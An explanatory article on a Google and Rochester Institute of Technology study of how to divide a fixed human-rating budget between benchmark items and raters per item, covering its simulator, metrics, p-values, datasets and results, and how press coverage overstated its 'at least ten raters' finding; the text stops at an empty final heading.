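# How many human raters an AI benchmark needs: the Google and Rochester Institute of Technology study

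## What the study asked and the terms it uses

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test examples with a rule for scoring the answers. Some examples require judgment, such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe. Developers have to score the answers to these against human ratings, and they usually ask three to five people to rate each example. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), found that three to five raters are often too few to show reliably which of two models is better. It also found that how a team divides its ratings between examples and people matters as much as how many ratings it collects. Both results come from simulations that used artificial ratings modelled on real datasets.

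The finding matters because human judgments often determine which model is considered better or safer, and the margins are often small. Arena (2026), for example, is a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between two models' answers. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 held the top two places, with 1527 points (margin of error 10) and 1520 points (margin of error 5), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of one another. Arena's voters judge the models' answers directly, whereas the Google and RIT study concerns benchmarks on which people judge the test examples and models have to match those judgments. A small lead may be due to chance in both cases.

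### From ratings to a score

In a benchmark for spotting toxic comments, for example, each comment is an item, and each person who judges it is a rater (many papers say annotator). The study deals with ratings that are categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The gold ratings are the human ratings that models will be scored against.

Benchmark makers usually collect a few ratings of each item, keep the most common one and discard the rest. The most common rating, called the plurality vote (or the majority vote when there are only two categories), becomes the item's gold label. Each model then labels the same items, and a metric measures how well its labels match the gold labels. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of items on which the two labels match. In the study, the models also respond to each item several times, because a language model's output can vary from run to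 run, and accuracy compares the model's plurality answer with the human one.

Suppose that five raters judge two comments. All five call the first toxic, but only three call the second toxic. The benchmark labels both comments "toxic", so a model loses as much for calling the second harmless as for calling the first harmless, even though two of the five raters would have agreed with it about the second.

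The second comment's label could also easily change with a different panel. Suppose 60% of all potential raters find the comment toxic. A new panel of five would still have a majority for "not toxic" about 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 would about 15% of the time. If 95% found it toxic, a panel of five would have a majority for "not toxic" only about once in 900 tries. Five raters can therefore be enough for one comment and far too few for another, and you can't tell which is which from the final labels.

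The alternative is to keep all five ratings and use a metric that compares their distribution with the distribution of a model's answers. The study's main example is total variation, which measures the distance between the two distributions on each item and averages it over all items. Suppose that, over five runs on the contested comment, model A answers "toxic" three times and model B answers "toxic" every time. The models tie on accuracy because "toxic" is the plurality answer for both. A's total variation is zero because its answers split the same way as the human ratings. B's is 0.8, the sum of a gap of 0.4 on "toxic" and a gap of 0.4 on "not toxic". Such metrics are distribution-sensitive, meaning that they respond to the whole distribution of ratings and not only to the most common one.

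*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the same four researchers, represents the gold data as a table with a row for each item and a column for each response. N is the number of items, and K is the number of ratings per item. The rating budget is N times K, so 200 comments with five ratings each require 1,000 ratings, as do 50 comments with twenty each. The conventional benchmark reduces this table to a single column before anyone computes a score.

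N is easily confused with the budget, which is the total number of ratings (N times K). Google's blog post, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), gives the range of N in the simulations as 100 to 50,000 items, but in the paper that is the range of the budget.

### Reproducibility and the p-value

Korn and Welty define reproducibility as how easily someone can repeat an experiment, with the same code, data and settings, and get the same result. When the experiment compares two models, the result to reproduce is which model is better. A second team that draws new comments from the same source and hires new raters of the same kind should find the same model ahead.

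Building every benchmark twice to find out would cost too much, so researchers use a significance test. The test assumes that the two models do not differ, which is called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one by chance. If it is below 5% (p < 0.05), researchers by convention reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant. People often misread a p-value of 0.04 as a 4% chance that the models are equally good.

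Human disagreement can change the result of such a test, as a small example shows. Two models label a set of comments as toxic or not, and they disagree on 20 of them. On each of those 20, one model must be right and the other wrong. Model A is right on 15 and model B on 5. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 would be a coin toss, and a split at least that lopsided would come up about 4% of the time. The difference is therefore significant, with p = 0.04. But suppose the raters had split three to two on one of the 15 comments A got right, and a different panel would have chosen the other label. With that panel, the count would be 14 to 6 and p about 0.12, so the difference would no longer be significant, even though both models' labels were the same.

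An ordinary test misses this because it treats the gold labels as fixed and measures only how the result might vary with other items. Homan and colleagues criticize nearly all significance testing in AI evaluation for covering the variation among inputs but not the variation among responses to the same input, whether those responses come from people or models. The tests in *Forest vs Tree* cover both kinds of variation.

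Korn and Welty count a combination of N and K as statistically reliable, and therefore reproducible, when it yields p < 0.05. This is a reasonable working rule, but it is weaker than the everyday sense of "reproducible". If the true difference between two models is just big enough to give p = 0.05 in a typical experiment, the p-value in a repeat will fall below 0.05 only about half the time. The study's simulation deliberately makes one model worse than the other, so a p-value above 0.05 means that the ratings were too few, or badly divided, to detect the difference.

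### Forest or trees

When a team can collect only a fixed number of ratings, each extra rating of one item leaves one fewer for new items. Korn and Welty explain the choice with the example of judging a restaurant. You could ask 1,000 people to try one meal each, or ask 20 people to try the same 50 meals. Both methods produce 1,000 ratings. If each of the 1,000 diners orders a different meal, the first method has N = 1,000 and K = 1, while the second has N = 50 and K = 20.

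The first method gives a broad impression of the kitchen, but a bad mark could mean either that the dish was poor or that the diner was fussy. The second shows which of the 50 dishes everyone likes and which ones diners disagree about, but it leaves out the rest of the menu. Korn and Welty call breadth the forest approach and depth the tree approach. The paper uses the image a little differently, with N as the number of trees observed and K as the resolution at which each one is observed. The restaurant also doesn't exactly match the simulation. The same 20 diners eat all 50 meals, so a consistently harsh diner lowers the marks of every dish, whereas the study treats each item's ratings as independent of every other item's.

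AI evaluation has mostly taken the forest approach, which collects a few responses to each of many items. Homan and colleagues cite work from 2014 which found that, for training data, a single response to each of many items was worth more than repeated responses to fewer items. Pandita and colleagues point out that the habit of collecting three to five labels per item also comes from research on machine learning in general, not on evaluation. Training and testing are different problems, so methods that suit training may not suit testing.

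Pandita and colleagues believe their paper is the first to treat dividing a fixed human rating budget between items and raters as an optimization problem. They split the problem into three questions. What is the lowest total number of ratings that makes a comparison of two models reasonably repeatable? How small can K be at that total? How do both answers change with the dataset, the metric, the number of categories, and the choice between significance tests and confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values for the difference between the models)?

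### Publication and headline claims

The study was already eight months old when press coverage presented it as new in early April 2026. Deepak Pandita and Christopher Homan of RIT and Flip Korn and Chris Welty of Google Research posted their preprint on 5 August 2025 and a revised version on 10 December. The work was presented in Singapore at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, on 25 January, according to Underline (2026), a platform for recorded conference talks. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings version, appeared on 14 March, and its abstract repeats the findings of the August preprint almost word for word. Korn and Welty published a blog post on the study on 31 March.

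Most people who have heard of the study know it from the post or the press, where the first claim is that the usual number of raters is often too small. Korn and Welty say this about using one, three or five raters per item. Turner repeated the claim in the same terms in *New Google Framework Challenges AI Benchmarking Norms*.

The second claim is about how many raters are enough, and its wording changed between the paper and the press coverage. In the abstract, Pandita and colleagues report that the smallest sufficient budget "almost always occurred for K > 10", which describes the designs with the fewest total ratings that worked in their simulations. In the blog post, this became advice that practitioners "often need more than 10 raters per item" for reliable results that reflect human nuance. The Decoder dropped the "often" in the summary at the top of *AI benchmarks systematically ignore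 how humans disagree, Google study finds*, writing that at least ten are needed.

All of these versions come with the qualification that the better choice depends on the metric. According to Korn and Welty, a team that only wants to know whether a model matches the majority vote does better to add items, while one that cares about the full range of opinion does better to add raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues summarize the earlier result more bluntly in a May 2026 follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They describe it as showing that a larger K gives more reliable evaluations than a larger N, and add that distribution-sensitive metrics benefit in particular.

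The third claim is that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if a team splits them well between items and raters. The abstract is again more exact than the publicity. In it, Pandita and colleagues write that a budget of 1,000 or less sufficed for every dataset they tested "on at least one metric", so other metrics may have required more. Korn and Welty warn that with the wrong balance between items and raters, even a larger budget can lead to unreliable conclusions.

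## How the study simulates a comparison of two models

To learn which combinations of N and K give repeatable results, you have to run the same comparison many times, with new items and raters each time. Pandita and colleagues run each comparison 1,000 times, and their largest budget is 50,000 ratings, so a single combination of N and K at that budget would take 50 million human ratings.

Existing datasets can't supply enough data, because each has too few items or too few raters. Toxicity, the largest in the study, has 107,620 social media comments but only five ratings of each. DICES has 123 ratings of each chatbot conversation but only 350 conversations. Homan and colleagues applied their method to several of the very few test sets that publish every rating separately, and found that even those had too few ratings per item.

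Another drawback of real data is that no one knows for certain which of two models is better, so no one can check whether a test has picked the right one. A simulation avoids this problem by making one model worse on purpose.

### Origin of the simulator

Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) built the original version of the study's simulator, for ratings on a numerical scale, in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. For each item, it picks a mean between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) between 0 and 0.2, then draws the human ratings from a bell curve with that mean and spread. Model A's answers come from the same curve, and Model B's come from a copy shifted up or down by a random amount within a set limit.

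Wein and colleagues wanted to know how well a team with only one test set can estimate a p-value from it, not which N and K are best. They kept N at 1,000 and K at 5, which they considered typical of real test sets, and compared six ways of resampling a test set and eight metrics. The resampling methods that used only one rating per item generally did worst.

Their code became the *Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET)*, which the companion paper used to vary N and K for numerical ratings. A bell curve doesn't work for categories because there is no number halfway between "safe" and "unsure", so Pandita and colleagues draw a set of category probabilities for each item. They make model B worse by mixing noise into those probabilities, whereas the older version shifted an average. They compute confidence intervals as well as p-values.

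Korn and Welty write that the simulator is open source. The README of one public copy of the toolkit lists only two generators, both based on bell curves. One produces continuous ratings, and the other rounds them to the steps of a rating scale. Anyone who wants to rerun the categorical study should first check that their copy includes the newer generator.

### Drawing the ratings

For each item, the simulator first sets the probability that a random rater will choose each category. One comment might get 0.7 for "toxic" and 0.3 for "not toxic", and the next might get 0.1 and 0.9. The simulator draws this list of probabilities, called β (beta), from a Dirichlet distribution, which always produces numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

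A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter, α (alpha), for each category. The average probability of a category is its own α divided by the sum of all the α's. The sum itself controls how much items differ from one another. If μ is a category's average probability, the variance of that probability from item to item is

μ(1 − μ) / (sum of the α's + 1).

A large sum gives nearly every item the average probabilities, while a small sum makes raters nearly unanimous on most items. All three settings in the following table make 70% of ratings "toxic" overall, but they describe very different collections of comments.

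| Parameters for "toxic" and "not toxic" | Overall share of "toxic" ratings | Probability of "toxic" for the middle 95% of comments | Panels of five that agree unanimously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% | 2% to 100% | 57% |
| 7 and 3 | 70% | 40% to 93% | 24% |
| 700 and 300 | 70% | 67% to 73% | 17% |

Suppose the simulator draws β = (0.7, 0.3) for a comment. It then draws K human ratings, each with a 70% chance of being "toxic", and K answers from model A with the same probabilities. Model A therefore perfectly imitates the whole population of raters, although its answers will rarely match the K human ratings one for one.

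For model B, the simulator draws a second list of probabilities from another Dirichlet distribution to serve as noise. Suppose the noise for this comment is (0.2, 0.8). The simulator blends the two lists:

γ = (1 − ε) × β + ε × noise

Here γ (gamma) is the list of probabilities that model B's answers follow, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation. With ε = 0.2, B's probability of answering "toxic" is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and its probability of "not toxic" is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4. In effect, B answers like a person 80% of the time and from the noise the other 20%.

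An ε of 0.2 doesn't mean that B scores 20% worse than A. The gap between their scores also depends on the noise and the dataset. If the noise for this comment had happened to be (0.7, 0.3), B would have been identical to A on it. At ε = 0.3 and one rating per item, model A's average lead in accuracy is 4 percentage points on Toxicity and 10 on JobsQ1, a set of tweets about work. A team comparing its own models can measure the difference in their scores, but it can't look up ε.

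K sets both the number of human ratings per item and the number of answers from each model, so raising it from 5 to 100 increases both. Some of the apparent benefit of extra raters may therefore come from the extra model runs. The budget counts only the human ratings, and in practice model answers cost far less than human ones. A team could keep five raters per item and run each model 100 times, but the simulation doesn't cover that design.

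### Scoring one comment on four metrics

Suppose K is 5 and the draws for this comment give four "toxic" human ratings out of five, three "toxic" answers out of five from model A and two out of five from model B. The shares of "toxic" and "not toxic" are then (0.8, 0.2) for the human ratings, (0.6, 0.4) for A and (0.4, 0.6) for B. In the formulas below, g is the share of an item's human ratings in a category and a is the share of the model's answers in the same category.

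**Accuracy** = the share of items on which the category with the largest a is also the category with the largest g.

The plurality answer is "toxic" for both the humans and A, so A scores 1 on this comment. B's plurality answer is "not toxic", so B scores 0.

**Total variation** = the sum over categories of the absolute difference between a and g, averaged over items.

For A, this is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and for B it is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Lower is better. Textbooks usually divide the sum by two, so that the distance runs from 0 to 1, but Pandita and colleagues do not, so theirs runs from 0 to 2. This doubles every difference they report for the metric but doesn't affect p-values, because it also doubles the differences that arise by chance.

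**Wins** = the share of items on which A has the lower total variation, minus the share on which B does.

A is closer to the human ratings here, so A wins the comment. The Wins metric ignores the margin, so A's win would have counted the same with a total variation of 0.79. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, call Wins a meta-metric because it could use any other item-level metric in place of total variation.

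**KL divergence** = the sum over categories of g × ln(g / a), averaged over items.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a metric from information theory, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The calculation here uses its usual form, with the human ratings as the reference. For A, it gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092. For B, the same sum with 0.4 and 0.6 in the denominators gives 0.335. Lower is again better.

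For each pair of scores, the simulator calculates model A's lead. This is A's score minus B's when higher scores are better, and B's minus A's when lower scores are better, so a positive lead always means A did better.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Wins | 1 item | 0 items | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.092 | 0.335 | 0.243 |

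These four metrics measure different things only when each item has at least two ratings (K ≥ 2). With one rating per item, each source gives a single answer, and a model either matches the human or doesn't. Total variation is then 0 for a match and 2 for a mismatch, so A's lead on it is twice its lead in accuracy, and A's lead on Wins equals its lead in accuracy.

KL divergence can become infinite when K is small. Suppose A had answered "toxic" all five times. Its share for "not toxic" would be zero, so a single human rater who answered "not toxic" would make the formula divide by zero and A's score infinite. For a comment with β = (0.7, 0.3), the chance that model A misses a category the human panel used is about 14% at K = 5 and 42% at K = 1, even though A is the perfect model.

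Pandita and colleagues give no rule for zero counts, but the KL results they report are finite, so their code must replace zeros with some number c. At K = 1, a match scores zero and a mismatch scores −ln(c), so A's lead on KL divergence must equal its lead in accuracy times −ln(c). For JobsQ1 at K = 1, the reported leads are 2.864 on KL divergence and 0.104 in accuracy, which makes −ln(c) about 27.5. That puts c at roughly one trillionth, for which −ln(c) is 27.6.

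A replacement that small keeps the scores finite but lets zero counts dominate them. If A had answered "toxic" all five times, its KL divergence on our comment would be about 5.0, fifteen times B's. Its total variation would be 0.4, the same as with three "toxic" answers out of five. At low K, KL divergence mostly reflects how often a model happens to skip a category that some rater chose, and it would change with a different replacement for zero.

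### From scores to a p-value

One comment is too little evidence to show which model is better. On comments with these probabilities and five ratings per source, A alone matches the human majority about 24% of the time, B alone does about 14% of the time, and they tie the remaining 62%. The simulator therefore draws N items, scores them and averages the results into one lead for the whole benchmark.

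Suppose the benchmark had 200 comments, each with the probabilities in our example, and a budget of 1,000 ratings. A's lead in accuracy would average 10.4 percentage points across simulated benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

To simulate the null hypothesis, the program leaves the human ratings as they are and mixes the two models. For each answer from model A or model B, it tosses a coin to decide whether to draw the answer from β or γ. In the example, both models then have a 65% chance of answering "toxic", halfway between 70% and 60%, so any lead is due to chance. With 200 comments, these leads average zero and have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points.

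The simulator produces 1,000 benchmarks with the real difference between A and B and 1,000 with the answers mixed. For each lead in the first group, Pandita and Homan's program finds the share of leads in the mixed group that are larger. The average of these 1,000 shares is the study's p-value. For the 200 comments, it is about 0.04, so this design would just pass.

The test is one-sided, meaning it counts only chance leads in A's favour. The coin-toss example in the previous section was two-sided. It counted lopsided splits in either direction, which is more common and stricter. A team comparing two real models without knowing beforehand which is better would normally use a two-sided test and would need somewhat more ratings.

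The study's threshold is also quite a bit stricter than requiring p = 0.05 in a typical experiment, because its p-value is an average over 1,000 experiments, and a few unlucky experiments with large p-values can raise that average a lot. In the example, the average is 0.04, but a typical experiment has a p-value below 0.01, and about four in five experiments come out below 0.05. If leads follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an average of exactly 0.05 means that about 75% of repeats would be significant on the same one-sided test. That is close to the 80% that researchers in many fields aim for when they plan a study.

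The simulator can also draw any number of new benchmarks from the source, whereas a benchmark team has one set of ratings and has to estimate the p-value by resampling it. Wein and colleagues measured how far off such estimates can be. In one of their simulations with a small difference between the models, the true p-value was about 0.07 for mean absolute error, a metric that averages the distance between a model's ratings and the human ones. Resampling the items of a single test set gave about 0.20, and resampling both items and ratings gave about 0.34. The errors were much smaller for a version of Wins, where the true value was 0.002 and resampling the items gave 0.004. The budgets in *Forest vs Tree* are based on true p-values, so a team with one dataset may well need more ratings to get the same result in its own test.

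The 95% confidence interval comes only from the 1,000 leads with the real difference. The program sorts them and takes the 25th and the 975th, between which 95% of the leads fall. It then reflects the two around the mean, a procedure known as the reverse percentile method:

lower end = 2 × mean − 975th lead

upper end = 2 × mean − 25th lead

If the mean is 10 points, the 25th lead 3 points and the 975th lead 19 points, the interval runs from 1 to 17 points. The reflection corrects for leads that spread further on one side of the mean than on the other. It doesn't change the interval's width, which is 16 points here either way. Pandita and colleagues compare designs by this width.

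### The datasets and the grid

To make the simulated items resemble real ones, Pandita and colleagues fitted the Dirichlet parameters to five sets of human ratings.

| Dataset | Items | Human ratings | Categories in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments | 5 per comment, from a pool of 17,280 raters | 2 |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 per conversation, all from the same people | 3 |
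| D3code | 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness | from a pool of 4,309 raters in 21 countries | 2 |
| JobsQ1 | 2,000 job-related tweets | 5 per tweet | 5 |
| JobsQ3 | the same 2,000 tweets | 5 per tweet | 12 |

The Toxicity raters used a five-level scale, which the study reduces to two categories. The two Jobs datasets contain answers to different questions about the same tweets. JobsQ1 is about whose point of view a tweet takes, and JobsQ3 is about job changes, such as starting or leaving a job. Korn and Welty say that 4,309 raters labelled each D3code item, but that is the size of the whole pool. If every rater had labelled every item, the dataset would contain nearly 20 million ratings.

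The fitting method is maximum a posteriori estimation, which finds the parameters that are most probable given the observed ratings and a prior assumption about which parameters are plausible. Pandita and Homan prefer it to fitting the ratings alone because the prior should stop a small sample from producing extreme estimates.

Pandita and colleagues also ran the simulator on invented parameters to see what happens with more categories or with one dominant category. They varied the number of categories from 2 to 12. Every category had a parameter of 3 in the balanced version, and the unbalanced version raised one of them to 10.

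In these invented distributions, adding categories also makes items more alike, because it raises the sum of the parameters. In the balanced version, the sum is 6 with two categories and 36 with twelve. A difference in results between two categories and twelve could therefore come from the number of categories or from the smaller variation between items. Keeping the sum fixed would have separated the two effects.

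For each dataset, the simulator uses nine rating budgets: 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000. At each budget, K takes every value from 1 to 10 and then every multiple of 20 up to 500, and N is whatever the budget allows. Because K can't exceed the budget, only 282 of the 315 combinations are possible. Pandita and Homan report running these for each of the four metrics and for ε of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a total of 4,512 experiments per dataset.

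Some of these combinations would not be useful as real benchmarks. With a budget of 500 and K = 500, for example, 500 people rate a single item. Such a design can score well in a simulation if the simulated items are much alike, but one comment is not enough to decide which model is better at spotting toxic comments.

### How closely simulated items resemble real ones

The trade-off between items and raters depends on how much people disagree about the same item and how much items differ. If a simulator models either of these incorrectly, it will give the wrong K, and running it more times won't fix the error.

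Pandita and colleagues check their fit with mean absolute bias, which compares each category's overall share of the simulated ratings with its share of the real ones. This check is too weak. All three collections in the Dirichlet table above would pass it perfectly because 70% of the ratings in each are "toxic", yet most panels of five are unanimous in one collection and only 17% are in another. Comparing how often real and simulated panels split five to none, four to one and three to two would have distinguished these collections, and the researchers already had the data to do it.

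The weakness affects the two Jobs datasets. Their fitted parameters add up to well over 1,000, so the simulated tweets are almost copies of one another, as in the bottom row of that table. Under the Dirichlet formulas, two people rating the same simulated tweet agree less than 0.1 percentage points more often than two people rating different tweets. If the fit were right, the raters' answers would have had almost nothing to do with the tweets' content. That is hard to believe of a question about whether someone has changed jobs. It's much more likely that the fit went wrong, despite the prior meant to prevent extreme estimates.

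When all items are copies, rating a new item adds no more variety than rating an old one again, so a benchmark is no worse for having very few items. Real tweets differ from one another, so the Jobs results, which come from two of the study's five datasets, are little help in deciding how to divide a budget on a real benchmark.

Toxicity has five ratings per comment, which provide a good deal of information about the average level of disagreement but little about any single comment. A comment that divides people evenly gets a three-to-two split about 63% of the time, and one that 70% of people find toxic still gets one 44% of the time. At K = 100, the difference between these comments matters a great deal, because the majority is almost certain on the second but could go either way on the first. The simulator takes the proportions of such comments from the shape of the Dirichlet distribution,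 so its K = 100 results for Toxicity and the Jobs datasets are extrapolations from panels of five.

The Dirichlet distribution is also quite rigid. With two categories, it can put most comments at the extremes or most of them around one point in between, but it can't do both. A real collection might well contain many comments that everyone finds harmless, many that everyone finds toxic and a sizeable group that divides people evenly. With more categories, when one becomes more likely on an item, all the others tend to become less likely. But real raters often waver between two particular categories, so the probabilities of those two rise and fall together.

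DICES is the best test of large K because each of its conversations has 123 ratings. But it has only 350 conversations, so its results for designs with thousands of items and few ratings per item are extrapolations, as are its results for K above 123. No dataset in the study covers the whole grid.

The artificial models are also simpler than real ones. Model A imitates the raters perfectly, and model B's errors are random noise that the simulator draws afresh for each item. Real models tend to repeat the same kind of mistake, such as missing sarcasm, and a comparison usually involves two flawed models with different weaknesses. Pandita and colleagues did not test other kinds of noise, though they consider doing so "an important piece of the puzzle". They also leave out models that directly report a probability for each category, which would not need repeated runs. Their 2026 follow-up replaces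 the Dirichlet distribution with resampled real ratings and drops the assumption that each item's ratings are independent.

The most convincing check would be to collect new ratings with the recommended N and K and see whether the same model wins each time. Pandita and colleagues have not done this because their lab could not afford to collect several datasets with more ratings than anyone needs. Pandita and Homan list collecting new data for this purpose among the next steps of Pandita's doctoral research.

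## What the simulations found and how far they support "at least ten raters"

In the simulations, the best number of raters per item (K) was usually one or two for accuracy and between 40 and 240 for total variation. It was rarely close to ten. The main results, from the August 2025 preprint, are for ε = 0.3. For each dataset and metric, Pandita and colleagues report the smallest of their nine budgets at which some K gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the K with the lowest p-value at that budget.

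| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 200) |
| DICES | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) | 1,000 (K = 20) | 1,000 (K = 300) |
| D3code | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) | 2,500 (K = 60) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| JobsQ1 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 1) |
| JobsQ3 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) | 500 (K = 80) | 500 (K = 500) |

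The claim that 1,000 ratings can be enough holds for total variation and KL divergence on all five datasets, but accuracy and Wins need 2,500 on Toxicity and D3code. Although Wins is distribution-sensitive, it needs as many ratings as accuracy on every dataset, so using the whole spread of ratings doesn't always reduce the number needed.

The simulated budgets are widely spaced, so "2,500" means only that 1,000 ratings failed and 2,500 passed. Accuracy on Toxicity passed easily, with a p-value of 0.012. If the leads follow a bell curve, about 1,300 ratings would have been enough. The same calculation for total variation gives roughly 600 instead of 1,000. Total variation still needs less than half as many ratings as accuracy on Toxicity, but the exact ratio in the table depends on which budgets the simulations included.

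### The Jobs datasets and the number of categories

The two Jobs datasets differ from the pattern in opposite directions. On JobsQ1, all four metrics pass with 250 ratings, and three of them do best with a single rating per tweet. On JobsQ3, which uses the same tweets, every metric does best with at least 80 raters, including accuracy. Pandita and colleagues write that the p-value for accuracy rises with K in all datasets, but their table contradicts this for JobsQ3.

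JobsQ3 has twelve categories and JobsQ1 has five, which probably explains much of the difference. When people spread their answers over many categories, the most common one may be only slightly ahead of the next. A little noise can then change model B's plurality answer, and a large panel makes the change visible. At K = 100, model A's average lead in accuracy on JobsQ3 is almost 60 percentage points. But the simulated tweets in both datasets are near-copies of one another, so neither result is a good guide to real tweets.

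The invented datasets give a cleaner view of the same effect. These are the results for the unbalanced version, which has one dominant category:

| Categories | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 ratings (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) | 1,000 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| 3 | 1,000 (K = 2) | 500 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 40) | 500 (K = 100) |
| 4 | 1,000 (K = 4) | 500 (K = 120) | 1,000 (K = 40) | 500 (K = 240) |
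| 5 | 1,000 (K = 10) | 500 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 40) | 500 (K = 240) |
| 12 | 1,000 (K = 80) | 250 (K = 240) | 500 (K = 60) | 500 (K = 460) |

For accuracy, the best number of raters per item (K) rises from 1 to 80 as the number of categories grows from two to twelve, with the budget fixed at 1,000. So the advice to use one rater per item for accuracy applies to questions with two or three possible answers, and may be wrong for a benchmark that asks raters to choose among a dozen. Some of the increase may come from the items becoming more alike as categories are added.

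The effect of imbalance is harder to judge. Pandita and colleagues describe the balanced versions only in words, and the trends are much the same, with total variation benefiting more from a large K when there are more categories. The imbalance they tested is also mild. Korn and Welty illustrate this part of the study with an inbox in which 99% of the emails are spam, but in the simulated two-category version the dominant category has an average share of only 77% (a parameter of 10 out of a total of 13). With twelve categories, its average share is 23%. The study provides no evidence about how many raters a benchmark needs when only 1% of items belong to the category of interest.

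### Confidence intervals favour fewer raters

Pandita and colleagues also looked for the K that gives the narrowest 95% confidence interval at the same budgets. For total variation, this K is very different from the one found using p-values. The numbers of items in this table are the budget divided by K, rounded down.

| Dataset | Ratings | K with the lowest p-value | Items | K with the narrowest interval | Items |
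|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1,000 | 120 | 8 | 5 | 200 |
| DICES | 500 | 80 | 6 | 7 | 71 |
| D3code | 1,000 | 140 | 7 | 7 | 142 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 40 | 6 | 8 | 31 |
| JobsQ3 | 250 | 240 | 1 | 1 | 250 |

By this criterion, five to eight raters would be about right for most of the datasets, which is fairly close to current practice. On JobsQ3, the two criteria lead to opposite extremes, with 240 people rating a single tweet under one and 250 tweets with one rating each under the other.

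The width of an interval shows how much the lead varies from one benchmark to the next, while the p-value also depends on how large the lead is. For total variation, both the lead and the width tend to grow with K. In the invented dataset with twelve unbalanced categories, the interval at K = 1 is only 0.019 wide, but model A's average lead is 0.002. The interval therefore runs from about −0.007 to 0.012, and because it includes zero, it is little help in deciding which model is better. At K = 240 the lead is 0.023, with a p-value of 0.014.

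Interval widths at different values of K aren't strictly comparable, because A's expected lead on total variation differs between K = 1 and K = 240. For that metric, the intervals are therefore weak evidence for small panels. They are more persuasive for accuracy, because the intervals and the p-values both point to one or two raters on four of the five datasets. Intervals for Wins are narrowest at K = 1 on every dataset. For KL divergence, the best K is 100 in eight cases out of ten and 80 in the other two, which suggests that the search for narrow intervals stopped at 100.

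Most of the leads printed next to the widths in the interval table are unreliable. At K = 1, A's lead on accuracy must equal its lead on Wins, but the table lists 0.117 and 0.728 for Toxicity. The p-value table lists 0.040 for both at the same budget and K. The widths look sound, since a width of 0.050 around a lead of 0.040 implies a p-value of about 0.013, close to the reported 0.012.

The total variation figures also don't match the formula in the paper, which sums the differences over all categories. With twelve categories, the reported widths are a twelfth of what that formula gives, so the program evidently averages over them instead. This doesn't affect the p-values, but a lead on a two-category dataset can't be compared with one on a twelve-category dataset.

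### "K > 10", "more than 10" and "at least ten"

According to the abstract, the smallest sufficient budget "almost always occurred for K > 10." This is accurate if it refers only to the metric that needs the smallest budget on each dataset. Total variation always needs the smallest budget or ties for it, and its best K is never below 40. JobsQ1 is the only dataset where other metrics match its budget with a single rating per item. If the statement is meant to cover every metric, however, it is too strong, because only 13 of the 20 combinations of real dataset and metric have a best K above 10.

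Korn and Welty's blog post changes the preprint's claim more than its cautious wording suggests. The preprint describes how many raters the cheapest design used, whereas the post's "often need more than 10" describes what a team has to do. A team that can afford extra ratings doesn't need the cheapest design. Korn and Welty limit the advice to results that "reflect human nuance", which would exclude accuracy, but the heading above it states without that limit that the standard of three to five raters "is not enough".

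The Decoder's "at least ten are needed" appears only in the key points at the top. In the body of the article, The Decoder writes "generally need more than ten" and correctly explains that extra raters hardly help when the metric is accuracy. Readers who stop at the key points learn a rule that the rest of the article contradicts. Turner kept the "often" from the blog post.

Ten raters is not a special threshold in the results. The simulator tried every K from 1 to 10 and then jumped to 20, so "K > 10" could only mean 20 or more. None of the 20 best K's for the real datasets lies between 3 and 19. Ten is the best choice in only one of the 40 combinations in the two tables above, for accuracy on invented data with five categories. Pandita and colleagues write that total variation does best with "a small number of K > 10", an odd description because the panels in question have 40 to 240 people.

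Three to five raters, the usual practice, does badly by the same measure, as it is the best choice in one combination out of 40. In these simulations, it collects more ratings per item than accuracy on simple questions requires and too few for total variation. This is a fair criticism of current benchmarks, and it summarizes the table better than any single replacement number.

Related work by the same team doesn't consistently support ten raters either. For ratings on a numerical scale, Homan and colleagues found that even five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common metrics. In the May 2026 follow-up, which resamples real ratings, Pandita and colleagues found that the best number of raters ranged from 1 to 100 at ε = 0.3. Two distribution-sensitive metrics did best at 9 and 10 raters on Toxicity, but accuracy on DICES did best at 40, compared with 1 in the first study.

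### The best K and the smallest K that works

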